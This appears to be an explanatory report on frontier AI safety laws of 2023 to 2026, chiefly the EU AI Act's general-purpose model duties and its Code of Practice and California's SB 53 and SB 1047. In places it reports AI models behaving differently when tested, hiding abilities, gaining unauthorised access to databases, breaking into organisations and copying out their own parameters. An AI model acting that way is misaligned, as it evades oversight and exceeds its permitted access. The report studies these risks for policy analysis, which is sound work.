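# Frontier AI laws of 2023 to 2026 as safety rules made before a catastrophe

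## What frontier AI laws are, and what it means to regulate before a disaster

Frontier AI laws are statutes that place safety duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. Between 2023 and 2026, the European Union, California, New York, Illinois and South Korea adopted such laws. China took a different approach, and the United Kingdom promised a law. Frontier AI laws typically require developers to assess whether their models could contribute to a large-scale disaster, explain how they limit that risk, and report serious incidents to a public authority.

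Safety laws more often follow disasters than precede them, but legislators passed these laws before any AI catastrophe had occurred. This raises the questions of why they acted when they did and whether rules made without a prior disaster are strong enough to matter.

### Frontier models and the companies that build them

A general-purpose AI model (a "GPAI model" in the EU's AI Act of 2024) can perform many distinct tasks, such as writing text and computer code, and companies can build it into many products. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so a model at the frontier one year can be unremarkable two years later.

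Few companies have the resources to build a frontier AI model. A developer first runs a training program on an enormous body of text and other data. The program gradually adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Further training then refines the model for particular uses. According to the report, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

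The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) attributes the most advanced models to "a handful of companies". By mid-2025 the number of companies was closer to a dozen. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, had by then identified 33 models above the EU's size threshold, from developers in the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia. There were still far fewer of these developers than firms that make food, drugs or cars.

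### The harms that the laws address

The US state laws concentrate on rare events with very large consequences. California's SB 53 (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

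- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The EU's term is systemic risk, which the European Commission explains as large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from other models with an equivalent impact. This concept is looser and broader than California's. The Commission's description covers fundamental rights as well as safety and loss of control, and includes no casualty figure.

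The evidence for these dangers is uneven. The evidence on weapons comes mostly from tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It remained hard to judge whether a novice could also obtain the materials. The evidence on cyberattack is firmer, since criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in real operations. The same report concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control, but its evidence stops at December 2025. Eleven months later, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said that previously hypothetical risks had become "serious, documented concerns". Its examples were models that had exploited unknown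 software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

### Compute thresholds

A law has to define which models it covers, ideally in a way that a developer can check before training begins. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, so legislators have turned to training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

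For a language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of a word. The 6 comes from counting operations. Each parameter takes part in about two steps, a multiplication and an addition, when the model processes a token, and in about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the parameters. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

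6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 FLOP, and the US state laws' threshold for frontier models is 10^26. The model in the example is at more than three times the EU threshold but 36% of the American one, so its developer would have to meet the EU's heavier duties, while the model would not count as a frontier model in California. Epoch AI estimates that a real model, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, took a similar amount of compute, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

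The European Commission's guidelines for providers (2025) recognise two ways to make the estimate, one from the model's architecture and one from the hardware. *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, an article on the news site PPC Land, reports an example of each. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, matching the formula above. Another model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, for a total of 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, or about 1.3 × 10^24 over those hours, which implies that the chips ran at about half their peak.

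The legal effect of exceeding a compute threshold varies between laws. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. In SB 53, the compute threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, and the count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run.

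Compute is an imperfect proxy for danger. Developers increasingly improve their models by letting them work longer on each answer, and training thresholds don't count that compute because it is used after training. Outsiders also struggle to check compute figures because many developers publish too little to calculate them directly. When Epoch AI instead infers compute from a model's test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

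A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. Unless someone raises it, a threshold that covers only frontier models when a law passes will soon cover many others. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, seven months before California enacted SB 53. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

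### Company safety frameworks

The leading developers began publishing safety frameworks before any law required them to. In these documents, a company describes how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. SB 53 calls such a document a frontier AI framework. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Many frameworks rest on if-then commitments. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, describes the tests it will run, and sets a level of performance that would be unacceptable without extra protection. The developer promises to respond if a model reaches that level, perhaps by vetting users, guarding the model's parameters more closely against theft, or releasing the model in stages.

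The company chooses the level, which is the obvious weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. The tests have also become less reliable, because models more often detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

California built on this practice. Its legislature found that voluntary reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public, and SB 53 requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a framework. A company that departs from its framework breaks the law, although it still decides most of what the framework contains.

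### Disaster first, law second

The American drug law of 1938 followed a disaster, as such laws usually do. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug, under the name Elixir Sulfanilamide. The solvent was diethylene glycol, a poison chemically related to antifreeze. The company's pharmacist checked the product's appearance, flavour and fragrance, but nobody there tested it for toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the stock only because the label was false, since an "elixir" had to contain alcohol and this one did not.

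Congress had been considering a bill to replace the 1906 drug law since 1933. President Roosevelt signed it in June 1938, with an added requirement that manufacturers prove a new drug safe before selling it. *Part II* of the FDA's history of drug law credits the public outcry with reshaping the bill's drug provisions and driving it through Congress.

David Cavers, a law professor who had helped to draft the original bill, gave a narrower account a few months after the Act passed. In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, he wrote that there had seldom been reason to doubt that some new law would pass. The deaths led directly to the rule on new drugs, which none of the earlier drafts contained, and Cavers thought it quite possible that those drafts would not have prevented the poisoning. On this reading, the disaster did more to shape the law's requirements than to get a law passed. A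 legislature that regulates AI early may likewise leave out the provision that a disaster would have made unavoidable.

Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, call it a commonplace that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. In the "tragedy narrative" they describe, a dramatic event turns public opinion against an unregulated market, and the outcry spurs politicians to act. This account competes with capture theory, which explains regulation by the interests of the regulated industry. The dramatic event need not be an accident, since their examples include both the gas leak at Bhopal in India and Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which eased the way for the food and drug law of 1906.

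Political scientists call such an event a focusing event. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, and Thomas Birkland made it precise enough to study. Birkland's *After Disaster* compared the political outcomes of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out the resulting definition. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and it does harm, or reveals possible future harm, to a particular place or community. The public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time.

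The word "potential" is included because many disasters do not lead to policy change. School shootings in the United States draw intense attention but do not often lead to new policy. By contrast, the Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. DeLeo and colleagues add that one event is usually not enough to change policy, and that openings for change come from accumulated experience.

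This research leaves some room for laws passed without a catastrophe. Birkland's definition covers events that only reveal a possible future harm. Problems can also reach politicians through indicators, meaning statistics and other measurements. Indicators that mount quickly can force an issue onto the agenda much as a disaster would. But DeLeo and colleagues' examples are the 2009 swine flu and the 2014 Ebola epidemic, and in both cases thousands of people were already sick.

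### What counts as acting before harm

An anticipatory rule is a safety rule that a government adopts before the kind of harm it targets has occurred. "Before harm" is ambiguous, so whether the frontier AI laws were anticipatory depends on how one reads the phrase.

If regulating before a disaster means regulating before AI has done any harm, no frontier AI law qualifies. People were already using AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, and these harms were well documented.

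"Before a disaster" could mean before any harm of the kind a law targets. Whether the laws meet that definition depends on the danger. When California legislated on weapons assistance, the evidence came from tests rather than attacks. Attackers were already using AI when the state legislated on cyberattacks, although SB 53 describes a narrower case, in which the model conducts the attack without meaningful human oversight. When the EU and California acted on loss of control, the evidence was still largely laboratory studies and theory, and the first serious incidents outside the laboratory came in 2026.

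Regulating before a disaster could also mean regulating before harm on the scale that the statute describes. The laws did come before harm on that scale, but only partly before harm of that kind. The findings at the start of SB 53 mention "concern" that advanced systems could have dangerous capabilities, and they cite no incident that killed 50 people or destroyed $1 billion of property.

### The dilemma of early regulation

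Lawmakers who regulate a technology early must do so before they know what harm it will do. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. A society can easily change a technology's course while the technology is young, but by the time the harm is plain, firms and customers depend on it, and change is slow and expensive.

Recent AI policy reports call a similar problem the evidence dilemma. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, accepts that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but holds that "observe and mitigate" is not a viable policy where the harm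 would be severe. It proposes preparing now for some risks and deferring others until there is more evidence about the capabilities involved. This approach assumes that safety research will keep pace and that researchers will see each deferred risk coming in time.

A legislature can also write a law that produces the missing evidence. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues read SB 53 as such a law, under which companies disclose how they manage risk, public bodies check what they can, and later laws draw on the results. Legislators can also make early mistakes easier to correct. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when technology makes that necessary, and a California agency must review the definitions in SB 53 every year from 2027.

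A law of this sort relies on disclosure, which does not stop an accident. If a catastrophe happens before the evidence has led to stricter rules, the state will have little more than better records of the danger. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves call SB 53 a first step and say it should not be the last.

### What helps an early rule pass, and what makes it strong

An enabler is a condition that helps a safety rule to pass before a disaster. Seven recur in the history of AI law and of earlier technologies:

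- Expert warning: respected specialists say in public that severe harm is possible.
- Sudden public attention: something short of a disaster, such as a striking new product, brings the subject to everyone's notice.
- An existing legal template: legislators can extend a bill already in progress or copy a law from elsewhere.
- Cheap precautions: the rule costs companies little, often because they already do much of what it asks.
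- Few regulated firms: opposition has a narrow base, and officials can deal with each company directly.
- Industry consent: the leading companies support the rule, or at least do not fight it.
- Regret over an earlier technology: legislators believe that they acted too late the last time.

The American drug bill shows what can happen when several of these are missing. It had expert warning from the FDA and a template in the law of 1906. But Cavers recalled that the bill never drew widespread public attention, and that the industries it affected were so large and spread out that every member of the House of Representatives had some affected business at home. Most of those industries wanted a weaker bill, and it spent five years in Congress.

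An early rule can also pass precisely because it asks for little, so strength needs a separate measure. A strong rule meets six tests:

- It binds, so that a company cannot simply opt out.
- It sets a standard of safety or requires permission, and does not stop at disclosure.
- It covers the development of a model and its use inside the company as well as its release.
- Outsiders verify compliance, instead of relying on the company's word.
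- Penalties are large enough to matter to a company of the size in question.
- It survives pressure to weaken it, whether through amendment, delay or a higher level of government that overrides it.

The drug law of 1938 did well on several of these. It was binding, required approval before sale, and let the FDA inspect factories. Requiring approval only for sale was reasonable because a drug doesn't harm the public while it sits in a warehouse. But a frontier model with network access can act on outside computers while its developer is still testing it, and a law that applies only from release would not cover that.

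## The European Union's duties for general-purpose AI models

The EU's AI Act covers many kinds of artificial intelligence, from hiring software to chatbots, and only one of its chapters deals with general-purpose models. That chapter was added after the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. A few weeks before the final deal in December 2023, France, Germany and Italy were still trying to replace the chapter's rules with self-regulation.

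### How the duties entered the Act

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their use, banning some uses and putting its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an early legal analysis, traces the proposal's conformity assessment to EU product-safety law, under which a manufacturer must show that a product meets requirements before selling it. That approach suits products with a known purpose, but a model that can draft a contract, write software and answer medical questions has no single purpose to assess.

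OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the bill still needed the agreement of the elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. A scholarly note on the Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, links the inclusion of general-purpose models to the rapid spread of generative AI. In spring 2023, members of Parliament drafted duties for "foundation models", then the usual term for what the final Act calls general-purpose AI models. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* called this perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts.

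Parliament adopted its text on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament adopts negotiating mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Parliament put the new duties in a separate article, 28b. According to Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023), foundation models would not automatically count as high-risk, so they would not all face the Act's most onerous requirements.

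Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to negotiate a common text. The talks stalled on 10 November 2023, when Germany, France and Italy strongly opposed Parliament's approach, according to Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming*. Two European developers, Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral AI in France, had pressed for lighter rules. The three governments called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in a joint paper, which TechInformed quotes from a Reuters report. Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing each model. A company would face sanctions only after repeated breaches of its code, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*.

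The three governments argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. That is reasonable for a hiring tool, which does harm only when an employer uses it on applicants, but less so for the most capable models. If a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws, every product built on it may have that ability too, and the companies building those products may be unable to remove it. In late November, a group of AI experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models from the Act would be a historic failure.

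Spain, which chaired the Council at the time, had already proposed a compromise with stricter rules for "high-impact" models only. Parliament's negotiators had not ruled out a code of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The final round began at 3 p.m. on 6 December, and the negotiators agreed on foundation models within the first 22 hours.

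Parliament won binding rules, and Agence Europe judged that its approach seemed to have prevailed, but the structure of the deal is close to the Spanish proposal. The Council's press release, *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), describes transparency duties for all foundation models and a stricter regime for high-impact ones. The deal also kept codes as a way for companies to show that they comply with the law. The Council gave its final approval on 21 May 2024, and the Act entered into force on 1 August, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline Artificial intelligence*.

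The American drug law of 1938 had a similar history. In both cases, after an unforeseen event, legislators added a major safety provision to a bill already under way. The event was a mass poisoning for the American law and a popular new product for the European one.

### What every provider owes

The Act places its duties on the provider, usually the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to do four things:

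- Keep technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.
- Give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders who have opted out of having their works mined for data.
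- Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its parameters and architecture, do not have to supply the documentation or the information for other developers. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary. The exception does not apply to models with systemic risk.

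The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its 2025 guidelines says a company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider, and so takes on these duties, only in exceptional cases. Without this limit, thousands of businesses that fine-tune models for their own purposes would each have to produce a full set of documents.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. According to the same FAQ, the rules can still apply to a model that has not been publicly released if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The scope of the research exemption came into dispute in 2026, after AI agents broke into outside organisations.

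### How a model comes to carry systemic risk

The heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP of compute. This threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it, even though the capability standard rises as the most advanced models improve.

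Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. Providers know roughly how much compute they have set aside for a training run, so the deadline can fall well before the run ends.

When it notifies the Commission, the provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. It might argue, for example, that the training run was inefficient and produced a model well behind the frontier. The provider carries the burden of proof. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it must reject them, and the full duties apply.

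The Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria in SpringLex's *Annex XIII* (2024) include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the training compute, which the Commission may also infer from cost, time or energy use. According to the European Commission, the criteria also include test results, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. The Commission could use this route to designate a model whose abilities come from working longer on each answer, which the training compute figure does not include. A provider must wait at least six months after the designation to ask for a reassessment, and must give new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class.

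The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, or add other benchmarks, through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that avoids reopening the whole regulation. Under a recital of the Act, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. The threshold was still 10^25 in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, although more than 30 models had passed it a year earlier.

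Article 55 sets out what the provider of such a model owes in addition to the duties in Article 53:

- It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use.
- It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures.
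- It must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These clauses go beyond disclosure by requiring a provider to reduce the risks it finds. But the article does not list tests or set a maximum acceptable level of risk.

### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves much of that detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with contributions from companies and other interested groups. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties took effect, and followed it on 18 July with guidelines on who owes them (DLA Piper, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The code's chapters on transparency and copyright cover the duties of all providers. Its third and last chapter, on safety and security, is for the few whose models carry systemic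 risk.

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments that cover a model from training to the years after its release.

A signatory must approve a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a new model, and at least two weeks before release. For each main risk, the framework divides models into measurable tiers according to what they can do, with at least one tier beyond the model's present abilities. It also describes the safeguards for each tier and estimates when the company's models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. The company must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. During training, it runs lighter tests at points set in advance, such as a certain amount of compute.

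The company must complete a full assessment before it puts the model on the market. The assessment always covers four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes nothing equivalent to harmful manipulation. The company must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. It writes scenarios for how each harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates the harm's probability and severity.

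Testers must work at least as hard to draw out a model's dangerous abilities as the relevant attackers would, and they need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The company must also minimise the risk that a model hides its abilities during a test, though it can do so only as well as current techniques allow.

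Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one the company has already assessed, or the company searched early and could not find anyone qualified. In the second case, the company must treat the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty.

**The decision to proceed.** The company compares the results with its tiers, adds a safety margin, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it decides that the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. Because this rule covers development, it can apply to a dangerous model that the company never intended to sell.

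**Security.** Signatories must protect the model's parameters against theft, including by a team of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The chapter counts AI models as well as employees as possible insider threats, so signatories must also run models in closed computing environments, called sandboxes, to reduce the risk that a model copies itself to an outside system. A model less capable than one already available for public download is exempt from these measures.

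A company must give the AI Office a report by the day it releases a model, explaining why it considers the risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. The report includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge more than a summary score. A company acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version. Companies must generally update the report every six months for their most capable models. The public receives only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

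The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the model goes on sale. Under the American drug law of 1938, by contrast, a company had to apply to the FDA before selling a new drug, and the application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected.

**After release.** The company must keep monitoring the model and give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to it. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot hold up their findings for more than 30 business days. If something goes wrong, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

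| Harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own parameters | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

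The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These deadlines give the vague phrase "without undue delay" in Article 55 a definite meaning, at least for signatories.

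### Who signed, and what follows from refusing

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. Aleph Alpha and Mistral AI, which had pressed for lighter rules in 2023, also signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

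A company that refuses the code must still comply with the Act. Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider that does not follow an approved code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Meta therefore has to show how it complies for any model covered by the duties, and xAI must do so for transparency and copyright. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

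The code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Act reserves a formal presumption of conformity for companies that meet European harmonised standards, and the code serves as a stopgap until those standards exist. The code is voluntary, though companies must still meet the Act's duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the code says that a company may withdraw its signature at any time, and that the AI Office will ask for signatories' consent to any new version.

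### The AI Office's powers

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the market from that date. The Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the first year, the AI Office collected information and discussed risk assessments and safeguards with each company, in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

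The AI Office can start by requesting documents and information, as it did in 2026. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), dated 20 July, the European Commission can demand the source code, the model's parameters and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the evaluation. When choosing an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

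Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, or reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores these requests. If the provider offers its own commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

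In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures under the implementing regulation before it opens formal proceedings, including a ban on putting a model on the market. There must be a risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety, and evidence that at first sight shows a breach of the Act. The Commission can therefore stop a release, even though companies do not need its permission to release a model.

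Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, enough to matter even to a large developer. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It generally has five years from the breach to impose the fine, though an investigation restarts that period.

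The AI Office has not rushed to use its strongest powers. In a notice about the change of August 2026, the European Commission described compliance dialogues as the "first tool of choice" and said they would continue and might intensify. Formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough.

The Office has sources of information besides the companies' own reports. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel for whistleblowers and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can file a complaint if they believe its provider has broken the rules, as the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains.

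### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The Commission gained these powers just as the EU was postponing other parts of the AI Act. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would otherwise have started to apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) lists the new dates.

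| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models already on the market | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
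| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The reasons for the delay mostly did not apply to general-purpose models. The European Commission said consultations in 2025 had revealed problems with implementing the Act. According to White & Case, many technical standards, guidelines and assessment procedures for high-risk systems were still unfinished, and companies needed more time to prepare. Providers of general-purpose models already had a code and guidelines. Their duties were also in force when the Commission proposed the delay, as it noted at the time, so postponing them would have meant suspending rules that companies were already following.

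The number of organizations affected probably mattered too. The high-risk rules apply to employers, banks, hospitals and manufacturers across the EU, while the systemic-risk duties apply to a small group of developers, most of which had signed the code. Delaying those duties would have relieved few European businesses.

The Omnibus was the first serious round of deregulation, but it kept the duties for general-purpose models and widened the AI Office's role. The Office now supervises certain AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep some areas, including law enforcement, border management and financial institutions, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*.

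### Criticisms and replies

Many European businesses consider the duties too heavy a burden for the EU. After the December 2023 deal on the Act, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, director general of the business group DigitalEurope, asked "at what cost?" She thought the Act should have regulated uses of AI and that the late move to cover foundation models had reversed that approach, according to Sawt Beirut's *Europe agrees landmark AI regulation deal*.

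But the heaviest costs fall on companies that can afford to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, and most of these are not European. Smaller signatories can give less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for help, and developers of most open-source models need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. Regulating only uses would also shift work to the businesses that build on these models. Many of these businesses are small, and they can't inspect the training data or retrain the model. The objection is stronger for a company such as Mistral AI, which competes with much richer American developers. It will also get stronger as cheaper computing brings more companies above a fixed threshold.

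Another complaint is that the rules are vague. In Arab News' *EU reaches a deal on the world's first comprehensive AI rules*, Daniel Friedlaender of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby group, said that crucial details were still missing. The code and the guidelines have since supplied many of them, including the deadlines for reporting incidents. Some of the vagueness is also deliberate, because a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. The most important detail still missing is how much systemic risk is acceptable, which neither the Act nor the code specifies. The code defines an "appropriate" measure as one that is suitable and necessary for its purpose, which gives a company little help in judging whether it has done enough.

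The most serious weakness is the reliance on self-assessment. The company defines the risk tiers, chooses the outside evaluators, and decides whether its own model is safe enough to release, often while competitors are about to release theirs. The code limits this discretion by requiring the company to justify its tiers in writing, use evaluators that are financially independent of it, and bar the executive who monitors risk from also running research or product development. The AI Office sees the unredacted reasoning and can test the model itself. But it may receive that reasoning only on the day of release, so unless it steps in early, its checks will begin when the public is already using the model.

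## California's vetoed bill of 2024, SB 1047

SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, would have let developers decide whether their models were safe enough to release, as the EU's rules do, but it set a legal standard by which a court could later judge that decision. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. At the end of August it passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

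### The models it covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and that computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model took over responsibility for the result only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million.

From 2027, a state agency would have updated the compute figures every year, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar figures, except to adjust them for inflation. If the price of 10^26 FLOP of computing fell from $100 million to $50 million, a training run of that size would fall outside the law, and the effective threshold would double to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the June version, accepted that legislators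 might have to amend the cost figure for this reason.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a human did it. Other harms of similar severity also counted, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

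### What it required

The bill would have required developers, starting before training, to protect a model against theft and misuse and to be able to shut it down promptly. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control, but the developer first had to consider whether a sudden stop would disrupt critical infrastructure. Developers would also have had to write, publish and follow a safety protocol that included tests for critical harm and the conditions for a shutdown. They could have redacted trade secrets from the public copy, but the attorney general could have demanded the full text.

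The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In judging whether a developer had done so, a court would have considered how good its safety protocol was, whether staff had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

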